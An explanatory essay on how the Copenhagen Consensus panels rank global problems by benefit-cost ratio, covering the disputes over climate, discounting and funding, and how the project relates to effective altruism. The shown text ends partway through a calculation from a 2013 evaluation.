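# The Copenhagen Consensus and effective altruism: two ways of ranking the world's problems

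## What the Copenhagen Consensus is and how its panels rank problems

The Copenhagen Consensus is a series of projects in which small panels of economists rank proposals for improving the world by comparing the cost of each with the good it would do. Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish statistician and author, started the series in 2004, and the think tank he leads, the Copenhagen Consensus Center (the Center), has run it since 2006. Effective altruism, a movement that took shape a few years after the first panel met, addresses nearly the same question, using evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given money or time. The two mostly agree on health in poor countries. They disagree about the risk from advanced artificial intelligence, which effective altruists came to count among their top priorities and which does not appear in the global rankings of 2004, 2008 and 2012.

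Lomborg taught statistics in the political science department of the University of Aarhus. In 1998 he published four long articles on the state of the environment in a leading Danish newspaper. They started a debate that produced more than 400 further articles, according to the Carnegie Council's *Global Crises, Global Solutions* (2005). His book *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001) spread the debate abroad. According to *An unbalanced panel* (2004), by his critic Quiggin, one of Lomborg's favourite arguments was that governments would do more good by spending money on clean water than on slowing global warming. The Copenhagen Consensus set up a procedure for making comparisons of this kind.

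In 2002 Lomborg became the first director of the Environmental Assessment Institute, a Danish government body, and in that post he organised the first conference, held in Copenhagen from 24 to 28 May 2004. The Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Our story* lists the sponsors as the Danish Ministry of the Environment, *The Economist* and two brewery-funded foundations, the Tuborg Foundation and the Carlsberg Bequest. Lomborg asked the panel how best to advance global welfare, particularly in developing countries, if governments had an extra $50 billion to spend. The sum was hypothetical and was meant to force a choice. Accounts differ on the period over which it would be spent. *How would you spend $50 billion?*, the Copenhagen Consensus Center's notice for the conference book, gives four years, one panel member later wrote five, and the official results give none.

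### Costs, benefits and the ratio between them

Cost-benefit analysis puts a money value on everything a project costs and everything it achieves, so that analysts can compare projects as different as a health programme and an irrigation scheme. The benefit-cost ratio is the value of the benefits divided by the costs, both in present value. A ratio above 1 means the project is worth more than it costs.

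In *Giving Aid Effectively* (2006), Nancy Stokey, a University of Chicago economist who sat on the 2004 panel and the later global ones, explains the method with five imaginary projects. Projects A to E each cost $10 million and have benefits worth $120, $8, $200, $30 and $90 million, so their benefit-cost ratios are 12, 0.8, 20, 3 and 9. Project B is excluded because its benefits are worth less than its cost, and the rest rank C, A, E, D. A donor with $10 million should fund C, and one with $20 million should fund C and A.

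The ratio measures good per dollar, so a cheap project with a high ratio can do less good in total than an expensive one with a moderate ratio. The example doesn't show this because all five projects cost the same. A donor with a fixed budget works down the list until the money runs out, and may well spend most of it on projects some way below the top.

### How the 2004 panel worked

The process began with a long list of global problems drawn from assessments by the United Nations and its agencies. The panel cut it to ten "challenges": climate change, communicable diseases, civil conflict, education, financial instability, governance and corruption, malnutrition and hunger, migration, water and sanitation, and trade barriers.

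For each challenge, the organisers commissioned one specialist to write a challenge paper and two others to criticise it. Each paper set out a few concrete proposals with their costs and benefits. Lomborg's *Global Crises, Global Solutions* includes both critiques with each paper. The panel read the ten papers and twenty critiques, then questioned the thirty specialists over five days, for three hours each morning and three each afternoon, and Stokey recalls members making calculations over lunch.

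The panel had eight members, three of whom, Robert Fogel, Vernon Smith and Douglass North, held Nobel prizes. The other five were Stokey, Thomas Schelling, Jagdish Bhagwati, Justin Yifu Lin and Bruno Frey. *The Copenhagen Consensus*, a later page on the Copenhagen Consensus Center's website, describes a panel of nine economists, including four laureates, probably because the organisers had announced nine members in March 2004. That list, which Quiggin reproduced, included the laureate James Heckman, who is not among the eight who signed the results.

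The members then used their own judgment to rank the proposals. Only about half of the proposals came with benefit-cost ratios, and Stokey thinks even "rough estimate" is too generous for some of those. The ratio of 5 for water and sanitation left out the lives that clean water saves, and the cost figure for trade reform was deliberately high. Each member corrected for such things as they saw fit, explicitly or by feel, and ranked as many proposals as they felt able to judge. Stokey remarks that accurate ratios would have made the panel unnecessary, since anyone could have sorted them.

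The organisers then took the median of the individual rankings, the middle one when they are lined up in order, which limits the effect of strong opinions. *How to Spend $75 Billion to Make the World a Better Place* (Lomborg, 2013) prints the individual rankings from the 2012 round. The laureate Finn Kydland gave third place to a scheme for emptying latrines as a business, which the group ranked twenty-first. His ranking would have moved the scheme up under an average, but, as he points out, once he was on the favourable side of the median it made no difference whether he put it third or twentieth.

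The Economist, whose correspondent sat in on the private sessions, acknowledged that a median produces a group ranking whether or not the members agree. But it reported that the individual lists were much alike and that all eight members endorsed the result. The magazine was a sponsor and therefore not an independent source, but Stokey reads the published rankings the same way, with strong agreement on the top two proposals, moderate disagreement about the next two, and unanimity at the bottom.

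### What a life counted for

Many of the proposals would save lives, and comparing them with trade reform requires putting a monetary value on each death averted. Economists call this the value of a statistical life and usually infer it from what people pay to reduce small risks, such as the extra price of a car with airbags.

Many of the challenge paper authors had done something cruder. They valued a year of life at the average yearly income of the region, often around $1,000. The panel quickly agreed that this was far too low and decided to value a life as the person living it would. Evidence from rich countries suggested that people value a year of life at about five times their annual income. To get from a year to a life, Stokey divides by the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a future benefit shrinks when stated in today's money. At 5 percent, a stream of $5,000 a year that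 never ends is worth

5 × $1,000 / 0.05 = $100,000

today. No life is endless, but at 5 percent the distant years add little, so the shortcut does modest harm for someone young.

The authors' method gives $20,000 under the same formula, so the panel's choice raised the value of a life fivefold and improved the standing of every health proposal. The malaria package had a stated ratio of 39 with life-years valued at income alone. If all of its benefits came from saved lives, the panel's figure would raise that ratio to nearly 200. Stokey attributes much of the agreement at the top of the list to this shared view of what a life is worth. The panel's method ties the value of a life to income, so the same formula would give a far higher figure in Denmark than in Malawi. It also assumes that the multiple of five, which comes from a finding about people in rich countries, holds for people who are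 very poor.

By 2012 the organisers had told all authors to use the same two values, $1,000 and $5,000, for a disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The higher value is the one the 2004 panel used.

### What the panel left out

*The Economist* counted 38 proposals in the challenge papers, of which the panel ranked 17. The panel included only proposals that appeared on at least five of its eight members' individual lists.

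The panel left 21 proposals unranked, most of them because it lacked information. It thought civil wars were even more costly than people generally assume and would have ranked any reliable way of preventing them very high, but it doubted that the proposed measures would work. It ranked no education proposals because extra money for schools does little where nobody holds the schools to account. Stokey's own rough estimate for abolishing primary school fees in Uganda was a benefit-cost ratio of 20, higher than the ratios of several ranked proposals.

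The most striking omission was the complete proposal with the highest stated ratio of benefits to costs. Borrowers in emerging markets usually have to borrow in dollars or euros, so when their own currency falls, their debts grow and a financial crisis may follow. In his paper on financial instability, Barry Eichengreen proposed that the World Bank and the large rich countries issue some of their bonds in an index of emerging-market currencies, which would create a market that poorer borrowers could then use. He estimated the cost at $0.5 billion a year, mainly the extra interest that investors would demand, and the benefit from avoided crises at $107 billion, a ratio of 214.

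The panel left it unranked. Stokey asks why, if the gains were so large, private investors had not already built the market. She adds that any country could avoid the problem by adopting the dollar, and that none had done so for this reason. This point is weaker than it looks, since Ecuador and El Salvador had both recently adopted the dollar. Her main objection is that nobody had ever tried anything like the scheme, so the true ratio might be enormous or zero.

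The panel could have handled that doubt by weighting the benefit by its probability. Even with a one-in-ten chance of achieving the full benefit, the proposal's expected benefit-cost ratio would be about 21, higher than that of the crop research the panel placed fifth. Most members did not feel able to estimate the odds, so they set the proposal aside. Leaving such proposals unranked is defensible for a panel with a week to decide, but it favours those with a track record, and readers can infer little about a proposal's worth from its lack of a rank.

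The panel also excluded political difficulty from the costs. In the official results of the Copenhagen Consensus, the members explain that they counted only the economic costs that would remain once a government had decided to act. Free trade could therefore rank third, although the hard part is getting governments to agree to it.

### The rankings of 2004, 2008 and 2012

The Center repeated the exercise globally in 2008 and 2012, each time with an imaginary budget of $75 billion over four years. The 2008 results come from the Center's *Copenhagen Consensus 2008* (2008), and the 2012 results come from Lomborg's book.

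| | 2004 | 2008 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $50 billion | $75 billion | $75 billion |
| Panel | 8 economists | 8 economists | 5 economists |
| Proposals ranked | 17 | 30 | 30 |
| 1st | HIV/AIDS control | Vitamin A and zinc for children | Bundled nutrition for preschool children |
| 2nd | Micronutrients | Doha trade agreement | Subsidy for malaria drugs |
| 3rd | Free trade | Iron and iodine in food | Childhood immunisation |
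| 4th | Malaria control | Childhood immunisation | Deworming of schoolchildren |
| 5th | New farm technology | Crops bred for nutrients | Tuberculosis treatment |
| Climate proposals | 15th to 17th: two carbon taxes and the Kyoto Protocol | 14th: clean energy research; 29th and 30th: plans with emission cuts | 12th: geoengineering research; 17th: clean energy research; carbon taxes unranked |

Cheap measures against malnutrition and infectious disease lead in every round, but the order below them varies considerably. Malaria ranked fourth in 2004, twelfth in 2008 and second in 2012. HIV/AIDS fell from first to nineteenth, then ranked fourteenth in 2012 as a proposal for vaccine research. Changes in the panel explain some of this, though five of the eight members in 2008 had also served in 2004. Changes in the proposals probably explain more. The 2004 HIV entry was a $27 billion prevention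 package, while the 2012 malaria entry was a subsidy for one class of drugs, at $300 million a year, which its authors expected to prevent 300,000 child deaths annually. Because the panels rank specific proposals, their lists don't show that one problem as a whole outranks another.

The top three proposals in 2008 would together use less than 2 percent of the $18.75 billion available annually. Vitamin and zinc supplements, ranked first, would cost $60 million a year; the trade agreement in second place needed no budget; and food fortification, ranked third, would cost $286 million a year. Lower school fees and better schooling for girls, ranked seventh and eighth, took more than 60 percent of the money. It ran out partway through the thirteenth proposal, tuberculosis treatment, so clean energy research, ranked fourteenth, narrowly missed funding. In 2012 the money reached the sixteenth proposal,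 and clean energy research was seventeenth.

Robert Mundell, another laureate on the 2012 panel, described a more refined way of dividing the money. He wrote that returns fall as a programme grows, so the panel had followed the textbook rule and chosen amounts at which every funded project would yield the same rate of return. According to the book's note on the budget, however, the amounts were based on the authors' proposals and the panel's views of what was appropriate. The authors mostly gave a benefit-cost ratio for only one size of programme, so the panel could only have equalised the returns by judgment.

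The panels also changed how they treated political obstacles. Trade reform came third in 2004 and second in 2008, when the panel ranked it despite acknowledging that the biggest barrier was political. In 2012 the Center commissioned working papers on trade and corruption, but the panel kept both subjects off the list because the barriers were "political rather than financial". The estimated gains from a trade agreement were still $12 trillion to $64 trillion in present value, against costs below $400 billion, a ratio of at least 30. Trade reform would have belonged near the top under the 2004 rule.

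### From global lists to targets and countries

The next project was meant to inform the United Nations' negotiations in 2014 and 2015 over the Sustainable Development Goals, its agenda for 2016 to 2030, which ended with the adoption of 169 targets. The Center had more than a hundred researchers assess over 100 proposed targets in 22 areas. Kydland, Schelling and Stokey reduced these to the 19 they thought the best value, which according to the Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Smart Development Goals* would together return more than $15 for each dollar spent. One was halving malaria infections, at a cost of $0.6 billion and with 440,000 lives saved a year. Freer trade returned, as did a form of carbon tax, within a target to tax energy in proportion to the damage from air pollution and carbon dioxide. The summary gives no cost for eliminating violence against women or for gender equality in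 ownership and politics, so readers cannot use it to check those two targets against the standard applied to the rest.

National projects followed. Bangladesh Priorities, launched in 2015, aimed to identify what policymakers, donors, charities and businesses should do first to achieve the most good for each taka, the local currency. A project for Haiti began in 2016, and one for the Indian states of Rajasthan and Andhra Pradesh began in 2017 with the Tata Trusts, an Indian philanthropy. The 2004 panel had refused to rank four of the five governance proposals because their costs would vary with each country's institutions. Working in one country eases this difficulty because researchers can at least examine its institutions.

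One such reform, moving government purchasing online, has the highest benefit-cost ratio in the Center's largest recent effort, a set of twelve papers that the *Journal of Benefit-Cost Analysis* published in 2023 and that Lomborg presented to general readers in *Best Things First*. The ratios run from 18 for nutrition to 125 for online purchasing, where more open bidding lowers prices and leaves less room for corruption. The purchasing paper estimates the long-run saving at 6.75 percent of what governments pay. The ratio of 125 is an average of results that range from about 8 in a small, poor country such as Liberia to over 300 in a mid-sized, somewhat richer one.

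Two sets of totals are commonly cited for the twelve policies, and they give different ratios of benefits to costs. In the papers, the package costs $41 billion a year and yields $2.14 trillion in benefits, which gives the often-repeated ratio of 52. Lomborg's popular summary is about $35 billion a year for 4.2 million lives saved and $1.1 trillion in extra income for the poorer half of the world. Those dollar figures give a ratio of only 31, mainly because the $1.1 trillion covers only economic gains, while the $2.14 trillion also includes the money value of better health and longer lives, which is nearly half of that total.

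That half depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to a life, which now rises over time. In the tuberculosis paper, averting a death is worth $98,700 in 2020, almost exactly the 2004 panel's figure, and the value rises with incomes to $212,000 in 2030 and $456,000 in 2050.

### Who has paid for the work

The Danish state funded the Center from 2006 to 2012, reportedly with about £1 million a year. In 2008 the Center's address was at Copenhagen Business School. When a new Danish government ended this funding, Lomborg carried on with an American non-profit with an address in Massachusetts, which took in $2.9 million in 2015. That year the Australian government offered A$4 million for a sister centre at the University of Western Australia. Staff and students protested, and the university pulled out within weeks of the announcement.

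Some projects have had named partners, such as the Rush Foundation for a 2011 study of HIV in Africa and the Tata Trusts in India. The Center says it takes no donations from fossil fuel companies, but it has not published a full list of its donors. In 2015 the climate news site DeSmog identified the American hedge fund manager Paul Singer as a donor.

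## The dispute over climate change and the fairness of the ranking

The 2004 panel put its three climate proposals in the last three places and rated them "bad" investments. Its critics object to different steps in the reasoning. Set out in full, the case for ranking climate last runs as follows:

1. Governments have a fixed sum to spend, and the world's problems compete for it.
2. The climate proposals put to the panel were the realistic options.
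3. Analysts should discount future benefits at about the market rate of interest.
4. Economists are the right people to compare the proposals.
5. Lomborg has reported the results accurately.

Accurate reporting has no bearing on the ranking itself, but it matters to anyone who knows the ranking only through Lomborg's articles and talks.

### A fixed budget

In *Seeking a global solution*, a commentary in *Nature* in August 2004, Jeffrey Sachs objected that the panel's budget of $50 billion was too small. Spread over five years, it came to $10 billion a year, or 0.03 percent of the rich countries' annual income. Those countries were giving 0.25 percent of national income in aid and had agreed in 2002 to work towards 0.7 percent. Reaching that target would have added about $140 billion a year, fourteen times the panel's annual sum. Sachs argued that such a small budget favours cheap, narrow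 schemes. The panel rated HIV and malaria control "very good" and a broad expansion of basic health services only "fair", although Anne Mills, who wrote the paper on disease, had warned that neither HIV nor malaria control would succeed without stronger health services.

Lomborg replied that $50 billion was an optimistic but realistic figure, since governments often fail to pay what they pledge. Even with more money, he said, the list would still show where to spend first.

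Lomborg's argument is stronger on climate. A bigger budget would pay for proposals further down the list, but it wouldn't justify one whose costs exceed its benefits, and the panel thought this was probably true of all three climate proposals. Sachs is more persuasive on health. If malaria control works only where there are clinics, the two have no separate benefit-cost ratios, and ranking them fourth and thirteenth is misleading. In *The Copenhagen Circle of Solutions*, a review for a Danish aid charity, Christian Friis Bach (2008) found this kind of dependence in almost all the 2008 papers. He also gave an example of falling returns from the paper on malnutrition, which reported that reaching the last 30 percent of a population costs more than reaching the first 70 percent. A ranking could hold for any budget only if the ratios didn't change as spending rose.

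Michael Grubb, an economist and a lead author for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, rejected the idea of a shared budget. He told a House of Lords committee in 2005 that no government proposed to pay for an emissions trading system out of its foreign aid. Quiggin (2005), in *Copenhagen review*, added that the cost of cutting emissions falls on the whole economy. Under a global trading scheme, rich countries would buy emission rights from poor ones, which could spend the proceeds on needs such as clean water. Lomborg had left military spending and cosmetic surgery out of the comparison because their purpose is not to do good abroad. Quiggin replied that much the same is true of climate policy, which also protects the rich countries that pay for it.

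In *Copenhagen collapse*, Quiggin, posting as John Q (2005), reproduced a report from *The Economist* in which several participants described confusion over whether they were ranking uses of aid money or the world's problems in general.

*$50 billion*, in Times Higher Education, defends the exercise by comparing it to triage in an overrun hospital, where more patients die if they are treated in order of arrival. Triage makes sense because all the patients need the same doctors. If a carbon tax and a vaccination programme draw on different money, a government considering the tax needs to know whether its benefits exceed its costs, and learns little from its rank relative to vaccination. At the discount rate most of the panel used, the 2004 climate proposals failed this easier test too.

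### The climate proposals put to the panel

William Cline evaluated three policies in his 2004 challenge paper, *Climate Change Assessment*. The first was a globally coordinated carbon tax set at the level that was optimal in his model. The second was the Kyoto Protocol, which capped the emissions of developed countries but left China and India unrestricted. The third, which he called a value-at-risk strategy, set carbon taxes high enough to limit exposure to very bad outcomes. For this strategy, he assumed that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 9.3°C, compared with the usual range of 1.5 to 4.5°C.

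All three proposals were expensive in the near term. Robert Mendelsohn, a Yale economist and one of the paper's two official critics, proposed an initial carbon tax of $2 a ton, where Cline had proposed $150. According to the official results, the panel was interested in a tax that started low and rose gradually, but left it unranked because nobody had presented it in detail. The panel also called for more research into cheaper ways of cutting emissions. Sachs suggested that with more time, the headline might have been that the panel supported a carbon tax.

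In February 2005 two participants made the complaint publicly. Thomas Schelling, a member of the panel, told *The Economist* that it was misleading to show climate change at the bottom of the list as "bad", and that he would have ranked modest climate proposals higher. Mendelsohn said Cline's positions were so far from the mainstream that he had no choice but to reject them, and he worried that "climate change was set up to fail". Lomborg denied this, saying that the choice of a known advocate of early action could equally suggest that the organisers took climate seriously. But he accepted that a small carbon tax or investment in research would have ranked higher. Cline was unhappy with how climate had been portrayed, though he still thought the project well intentioned and worthwhile.

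Marginal Revolution's *Schelling is owed an apology (Lomborg too)* (2005), a reply to Quiggin, points out that he first complained that Lomborg chose vigorous opponents of Kyoto to criticise the climate paper, but then cited one of them, who thought the paper too alarmist, as evidence that the exercise was unfair. Neither Schelling nor Mendelsohn wanted Kyoto or anything like Cline's tax. Their dissent does show that the 2004 list ranked three drastic policies, so it can't support a claim about climate policy in general. Later rounds support this, since panels placed research into clean energy and geoengineering near the middle of their lists.

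The Copenhagen Consensus Center gave climate change a panel of its own in 2009. It commissioned papers on eight responses: climate engineering, cutting carbon, forestry, black carbon (soot), methane, adaptation, technology-led policy and technology transfer. Bickel and Lane, in one of these papers, describe the question as how to do the most good against climate change with up to $250 billion a year for ten years. The panel ranked research into marine cloud whitening, in which ships spray seawater into clouds to make the clouds reflect more sunlight, first out of 15 proposals. A technology-led policy came second, and research into spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere came third. Carbon taxes came near the bottom, partly because they take so long to affect temperatures.

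The yearly budget in 2009 was about 25 times that of 2004, so a shortage of money can't explain why carbon taxes ranked low. The winning proposal was only for research into cloud whitening, and the ranking doesn't cover its use. Cloud whitening could be cheap and quick if it works, but it might change rainfall.

The 2009 estimates for carbon taxes also had a weakness. Kåre Fog, a Danish biologist who runs the critical website Lomborg-errors (2009), examined the paper by the economist Richard Tol. Tol's model put the damage from a ton of carbon at $2, but his survey of published estimates in the same paper gave medians of $14 or more. At $14, a given cut in emissions would be worth seven times as much.

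### Discounting the distant future

At a discount rate of r, a benefit B that arrives in t years is worth

B / (1 + r)^t

today. At 5 percent, $100 three years from now is worth $86.38.

The choice of discount rate matters little over short periods. Stokey describes a project that costs $100 now and returns $100 a year for the next five years. Its benefit-cost ratio is 5 at a rate of 0 percent, 4.7 at 2 percent and 4.3 at 5 percent. If the same five payments arrive a century later, in years 101 to 105, the ratio is still 5 at 0 percent, but it drops to 0.65 at 2 percent and 0.033 at 5 percent. (Stokey prints slightly lower figures, 0.62 and 0.025.)

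The benefits of Cline's proposals lay a century or more ahead, and their ratios behave in the same way:

| Proposal in 2004 | Ratio at 0 percent | Ratio at 3 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal carbon tax | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Value-at-risk carbon tax | 3.8 | 0.3 |

Most of the panel used a 5 percent discount rate, which would lower the ratios further. Stokey defends that rate as within the range of market interest rates, and most of the other papers had used it too.

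Cline's case for a low rate separates two reasons for discounting. Economists often write the rate as

r = ρ + θg

where ρ is pure impatience, g is the growth of income per person, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. Cline set ρ at zero because he saw no ground for giving the welfare of future generations less weight than that of people alive now. He kept the allowance for growth, which brought his overall rate to 1.5 percent. The "0 percent" in the table is therefore probably the value of ρ alone. If the "3 percent" is too, the overall rate in that column is about 4.5 percent, close to the panel's.

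Mendelsohn called Cline's reasoning circular. He read Cline as arguing for a low discount rate because a high one makes distant damage look small, which assumes that the damage should look large. Cline answered that a high rate needs a better justification than usual practice in economics, though he conceded that his views on discounting "have not yet been accepted by the mainstream".

One reason to use market rates is that invested money grows. At 5 percent, $100 becomes about $13,000 in a century, so a government that wants to help people living then could do far more by investing the $100 than by spending it on something that would bring them $500 of benefits. But this requires someone to keep the money invested for the whole century, and the alternative before the panel was to spend it on HIV and malaria.

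On Lomborg-errors, Fog claims that the 5 percent discount rate was chosen deliberately to favour immediate problems. He also says that in 2008 the climate paper discounted the benefits of emission cuts at a higher rate than any of the other 27 proposals, and he thinks this is why emission cuts ranked last. According to Bach's review, most of the 2008 papers gave results at both 3 and 6 percent, while the climate paper used 5 percent, falling to 4. Fog is therefore right only when the comparison is with the 3 percent results. The choice of rate makes a large difference over a century, since a dollar of benefit a hundred years away is worth five cents today at 3 percent and two cents at 4 percent.

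Bach also found that papers on other topics departed from the common guidelines. The paper on water valued a year of life at ten times the recommended figures, and the paper on disease halved the loss from the death of a child under five. This looks more like loose coordination than a plan to rank climate change low.

The size of the damage was as contentious as the discount rate. Mendelsohn argued that older studies had overestimated it by ignoring adaptation and the benefits of a warmer climate. Grubb disagreed in Prospect's *Stick to the target* (2005). He cited a growing number of scientists who thought the IPCC might have substantially underestimated the coming changes, and he argued that governments should manage the risk even where nobody can quantify the damage. Anil Markandya (2008), who commented on the 2008 climate paper, thought the case for action was stronger than the paper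 stated, partly because it made no allowance for risk aversion. People pay more for insurance than their expected loss, and a ratio based on average damage doesn't account for that willingness.

Lower discount rates or higher damage estimates would improve the standing of the 2004 climate proposals, but only to a limited extent. Even at Cline's preferred rate, the best of them has a benefit-cost ratio of 3.8, about level with basic health services, which had a ratio of 2.5 to 5.8 and came thirteenth. The HIV package had a ratio of 43 and malaria control 39. In the 3 percent column, the carbon tax would break even if it prevented a little over three times as much damage as Cline estimated. To match malaria control, it would have to prevent nearly nineteen times as much as he estimated, even in the 0 percent column.

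A lower discount rate also makes health programmes look better, because it raises the present value of the years they save. At the panel's value of $5,000 per year of life, fifty more years are worth about $91,000 at a rate of 5 percent and $175,000 at 1.5 percent. Research that supports lower rates or finds greater damage from climate change could turn Cline's proposals from bad investments into good ones, but moving them to the top of the list would take far larger changes or cheaper ways of cutting emissions.

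### Economists as judges

Sachs thought the panel had the wrong members. It included no natural scientists or public health specialists, and economists had written nine of the ten papers. Apart from Robert Fogel, he wrote, its members were known mostly for work in other fields. He also thought the panel's evidence was too narrow and five days was too short. He compared the panel with a World Health Organization commission he had chaired, in which more than 100 specialists had spent two years on health in poor countries alone. The climatologist Stephen Schneider said that Lomborg should also have invited ecologists, climate scientists and philosophers. Schneider said they could have challenged the "one dollar, one vote" principle he saw in cost-benefit analysis.

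Lomborg answered that the panel was deliberately made up of economists, because they are trained to compare one use of money with another, while specialists in malaria or climate know their own subject. This answer would be fair if the panel had only sorted finished estimates, but its members also corrected the authors' figures and decided which proposals they could trust, which both require knowledge of the subject. Training in economics also doesn't settle the discount rate, since Cline and Mendelsohn, both economists, disagreed about it partly for ethical reasons.

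In his 2004 post "Copenhagen Consensus", Quiggin accused Lomborg of picking economists who already thought alike. He described the panel as generally on the right and, so far as its members had stated views, opposed to Kyoto. He named Kenneth Arrow, Joseph Stiglitz, Robert Solow and Amartya Sen as obvious candidates whom Lomborg had passed over. He did not accuse the members of taking orders, and he later described their discussions as serious and fair-minded. A reader of Quiggin's review pointed out that Lomborg had invited Arrow, who expected the panel to dwell on present problems and miss "the real issues".

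In 2006 the Copenhagen Consensus Center gave the exercise to a different group, which included the American ambassador to the United Nations, John Bolton. Communicable diseases again came first. This is evidence that the result does not depend on having economists as judges, but it is weak because the organiser and the hypothetical $50 billion were the same.

### How Lomborg reported the results

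Quiggin also accused Lomborg of using the ranking mainly as an argument against climate policy. He cited a newspaper article in which Lomborg gave more than half the space to arguing against heavy spending on climate change and at most a few sentences to any of the panel's top priorities. According to Grubb, Schelling, a member of the panel, told a conference that none of the climate contributors had addressed the question of how to spend $50 billion. Schelling later wrote of climate change's low ranking, "I wish I had objected more strongly."

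In August 2008, Gary Yohe, who co-wrote that year's main climate paper, made the most direct charge, accusing Lomborg in *The Guardian* of "deliberate distortion of our conclusions". Yohe's team had tested a plan to spend $18 billion a year on cutting emissions, rising in line with world output until 2100. Project Syndicate's *A portfolio approach to climate change*, by one of the paper's authors, puts the present cost at $800 billion and the damage avoided at $685 billion, a ratio of 0.86. But the team had also examined a portfolio of measures, and Markandya's comment mentions ratios of up to 7 for modest action, so citing only the plan that failed would misrepresent the paper.

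Ten days after Yohe's article, he and Lomborg published a joint statement agreeing that the "failure" of the emissions plan "could be traced to faulty design". This supports Yohe on the substance, since it attributes the failure to one plan's design and leaves open whether a better plan would succeed. It does not establish that Lomborg had set out to deceive.

Accusations of this kind are older than the Copenhagen Consensus. A critique in Grist noted that Lomborg's early climate figures included a range for the cost of controlling climate change, $3 trillion to $33 trillion, but a single figure for the benefit, $5 trillion, although economists considered the benefit much more uncertain. The Danish Committees on Scientific Dishonesty ruled against *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, but the ruling did not stand. Even Fog, who believes that Lomborg misleads on purpose, reports on Lomborg-errors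 that it was suspended.

### Whether cost-benefit analysis can choose goals

Tom Burke, a former director of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, rejected the whole method. In *The Guardian* in October 2004, he argued that cost-benefit analysis can help people choose between routes to an agreed goal, but that choosing the goal is a matter for politics. *A priceless proposition*, in Times Higher Education, similarly objected that the exercise lets one economic criterion displace all others. Steven Klees (2017) called Lomborg's faith in the method perhaps extreme. Bach thought the 2008 papers valuable but the ranking a "gimmick", and wanted democratic government to set priorities.

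Burke is right that the method can't supply its own values. Somebody has to decide what a year of life is worth and how much the welfare of people born in 2100 should count, and the climate result depends heavily on the second decision. But governments choose between goals whenever they pass a budget, and they also need to know what each option would cost and achieve. Stokey defends the analysis on the grounds that analysts have to state their assumptions, so others can dispute them, as Cline and Mendelsohn did over the discount rate.

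The panel's members wrote in the official 2004 results that they had given weight to "the demands of ethical or humanitarian urgency" as well as to costs and benefits. They did not explain how much weight, so a reader can't tell how much that judgment helped to put HIV first and climate last.

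## What effective altruists took from the Copenhagen Consensus and where their estimates differ

Effective altruism took shape around a few small organisations that advise people on where to give. GiveWell, which started in the United States in 2007, looks for programmes that save or improve the most lives per dollar, mainly in poor countries. GiveWell (2025) says it has directed more than $2 billion in donations and expects them to save over 300,000 lives. Giving What We Can, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord helped found in 2009, asks its members to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. In its early years it also researched charities.

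Some effective altruists regard Lomborg as a precursor, and one has placed him second in the movement's history, behind the philosopher Peter Singer. Others reply that he has never called himself an effective altruist. The first Copenhagen panel met three years before GiveWell started, but it is less clear that effective altruists got their ideas from it.

### Shared ideas and documented contact

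The Copenhagen Consensus and effective altruism share the idea that money for good causes is scarce, so donors should compare what it would achieve in different uses. Lomborg said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *It's Halftime for the Sustainable Development Goals. Are They Achievable?* (2023) that the Copenhagen Consensus Center and effective altruists are "in the same sort of head space". He differed from them on animals and the far future, including the risk from AI. He said that about 18 million people die unnecessarily each year and that he would help them first.

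EA Wiki's *Copenhagen Consensus Center* (2021) traces these differences to cost-benefit analysis. The prices used in cost-benefit analysis reflect the preferences of people alive now, so animals and future generations count only as far as those people care about them. The entry overstates this by suggesting that the Center considers only projects that affect the present generation, since the 2004 panel ranked climate proposals with distant benefits.

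The earliest documented contact dates from 2009, when GiveWell searched for promising programmes in the Copenhagen Consensus list and *Millions Saved*, a collection of large-scale successes in global health. GiveWell generally investigated a programme further if it appeared in either and resembled the work of a charity under review. GiveWell (2017) said it had seen no other independent expert panel try to identify the best philanthropic investments. GiveWell (2010) says its staff read the 2008 papers on malnutrition, disease, women, and water. Its website still holds a copy of the malnutrition paper, by Horton, Alderman and Rivera (2008), and as of April 2025 GiveWell (2025) listed the Copenhagen Consensus among its sources of programmes to review.

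Ord contributed to the rankings directly. The Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Toby Ord* (2014) lists a paper on infectious disease that he wrote with the health economist Dean Jamison and others for the 2012 round.

Charity Entrepreneurship, a London organisation that trains people to start new charities, has also used the Center's research. Its *Health and Development Policy* (2020) names the Center among six key sources for 256 ideas. Charity Entrepreneurship selected 31 of these for further study, including trade reform and crop research, which Copenhagen panels had ranked highly.

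One effective altruist reported that Charity Entrepreneurship was basing a round of research on the Center's 2023 papers, but this is hard to confirm. Charity Entrepreneurship's *CE Incubation Programs 2024 applications are now open* (2023) announces a programme on the most cost-effective Sustainable Development Goals but does not mention the Center. *Announcing Top Ideas for CE 2024 Incubation Program (August-October)* (2024) lists the four ideas Charity Entrepreneurship chose: campaigns to cut salt in food, a digital platform for migrant workers, ceramic water filters, and village groups for maternal and newborn health. Salt reduction and newborn care are also among the Center's twelve policies. Charity Entrepreneurship later withdrew the water filter idea, which is not one of the twelve.

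All of this contact came after GiveWell had started. Effective altruists used the Center's research, but none of this suggests that they got the idea of comparing causes from Lomborg.

The contacts also make the agreement on health less impressive than it looks. Jamison, lead author of the 2008 disease paper, had also been lead editor of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a 2006 report for the World Bank that estimates the cost-effectiveness of hundreds of health measures. His Copenhagen paper set out to build on that report, which effective altruists also relied on. GiveWell noticed that the authors overlapped so heavily that it had "essentially only found one suitable source" of expert comparisons. When the panels and effective altruists both favour cheap measures against infection, they are partly drawing on the same research.

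### Giving What We Can's evaluation of 2013

In June 2013 Robert Wiblin and Kristian Rönn considered on Giving What We Can's blog whether donors should fund the Copenhagen Consensus Center's attempt to influence the United Nations' development goals for the years after 2015. The research would cost about $0.8 million and already had most of its funding. Promoting the results to ambassadors, agencies and the public would cost up to $1.2 million more.

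They estimated the value of a donation by multiplying a chain of figures:

$2.3 trillion × 0.01 × 0.001 × (2 − 1) × 0.00125 / $1.3 million = 0.022 DALYs per dollar

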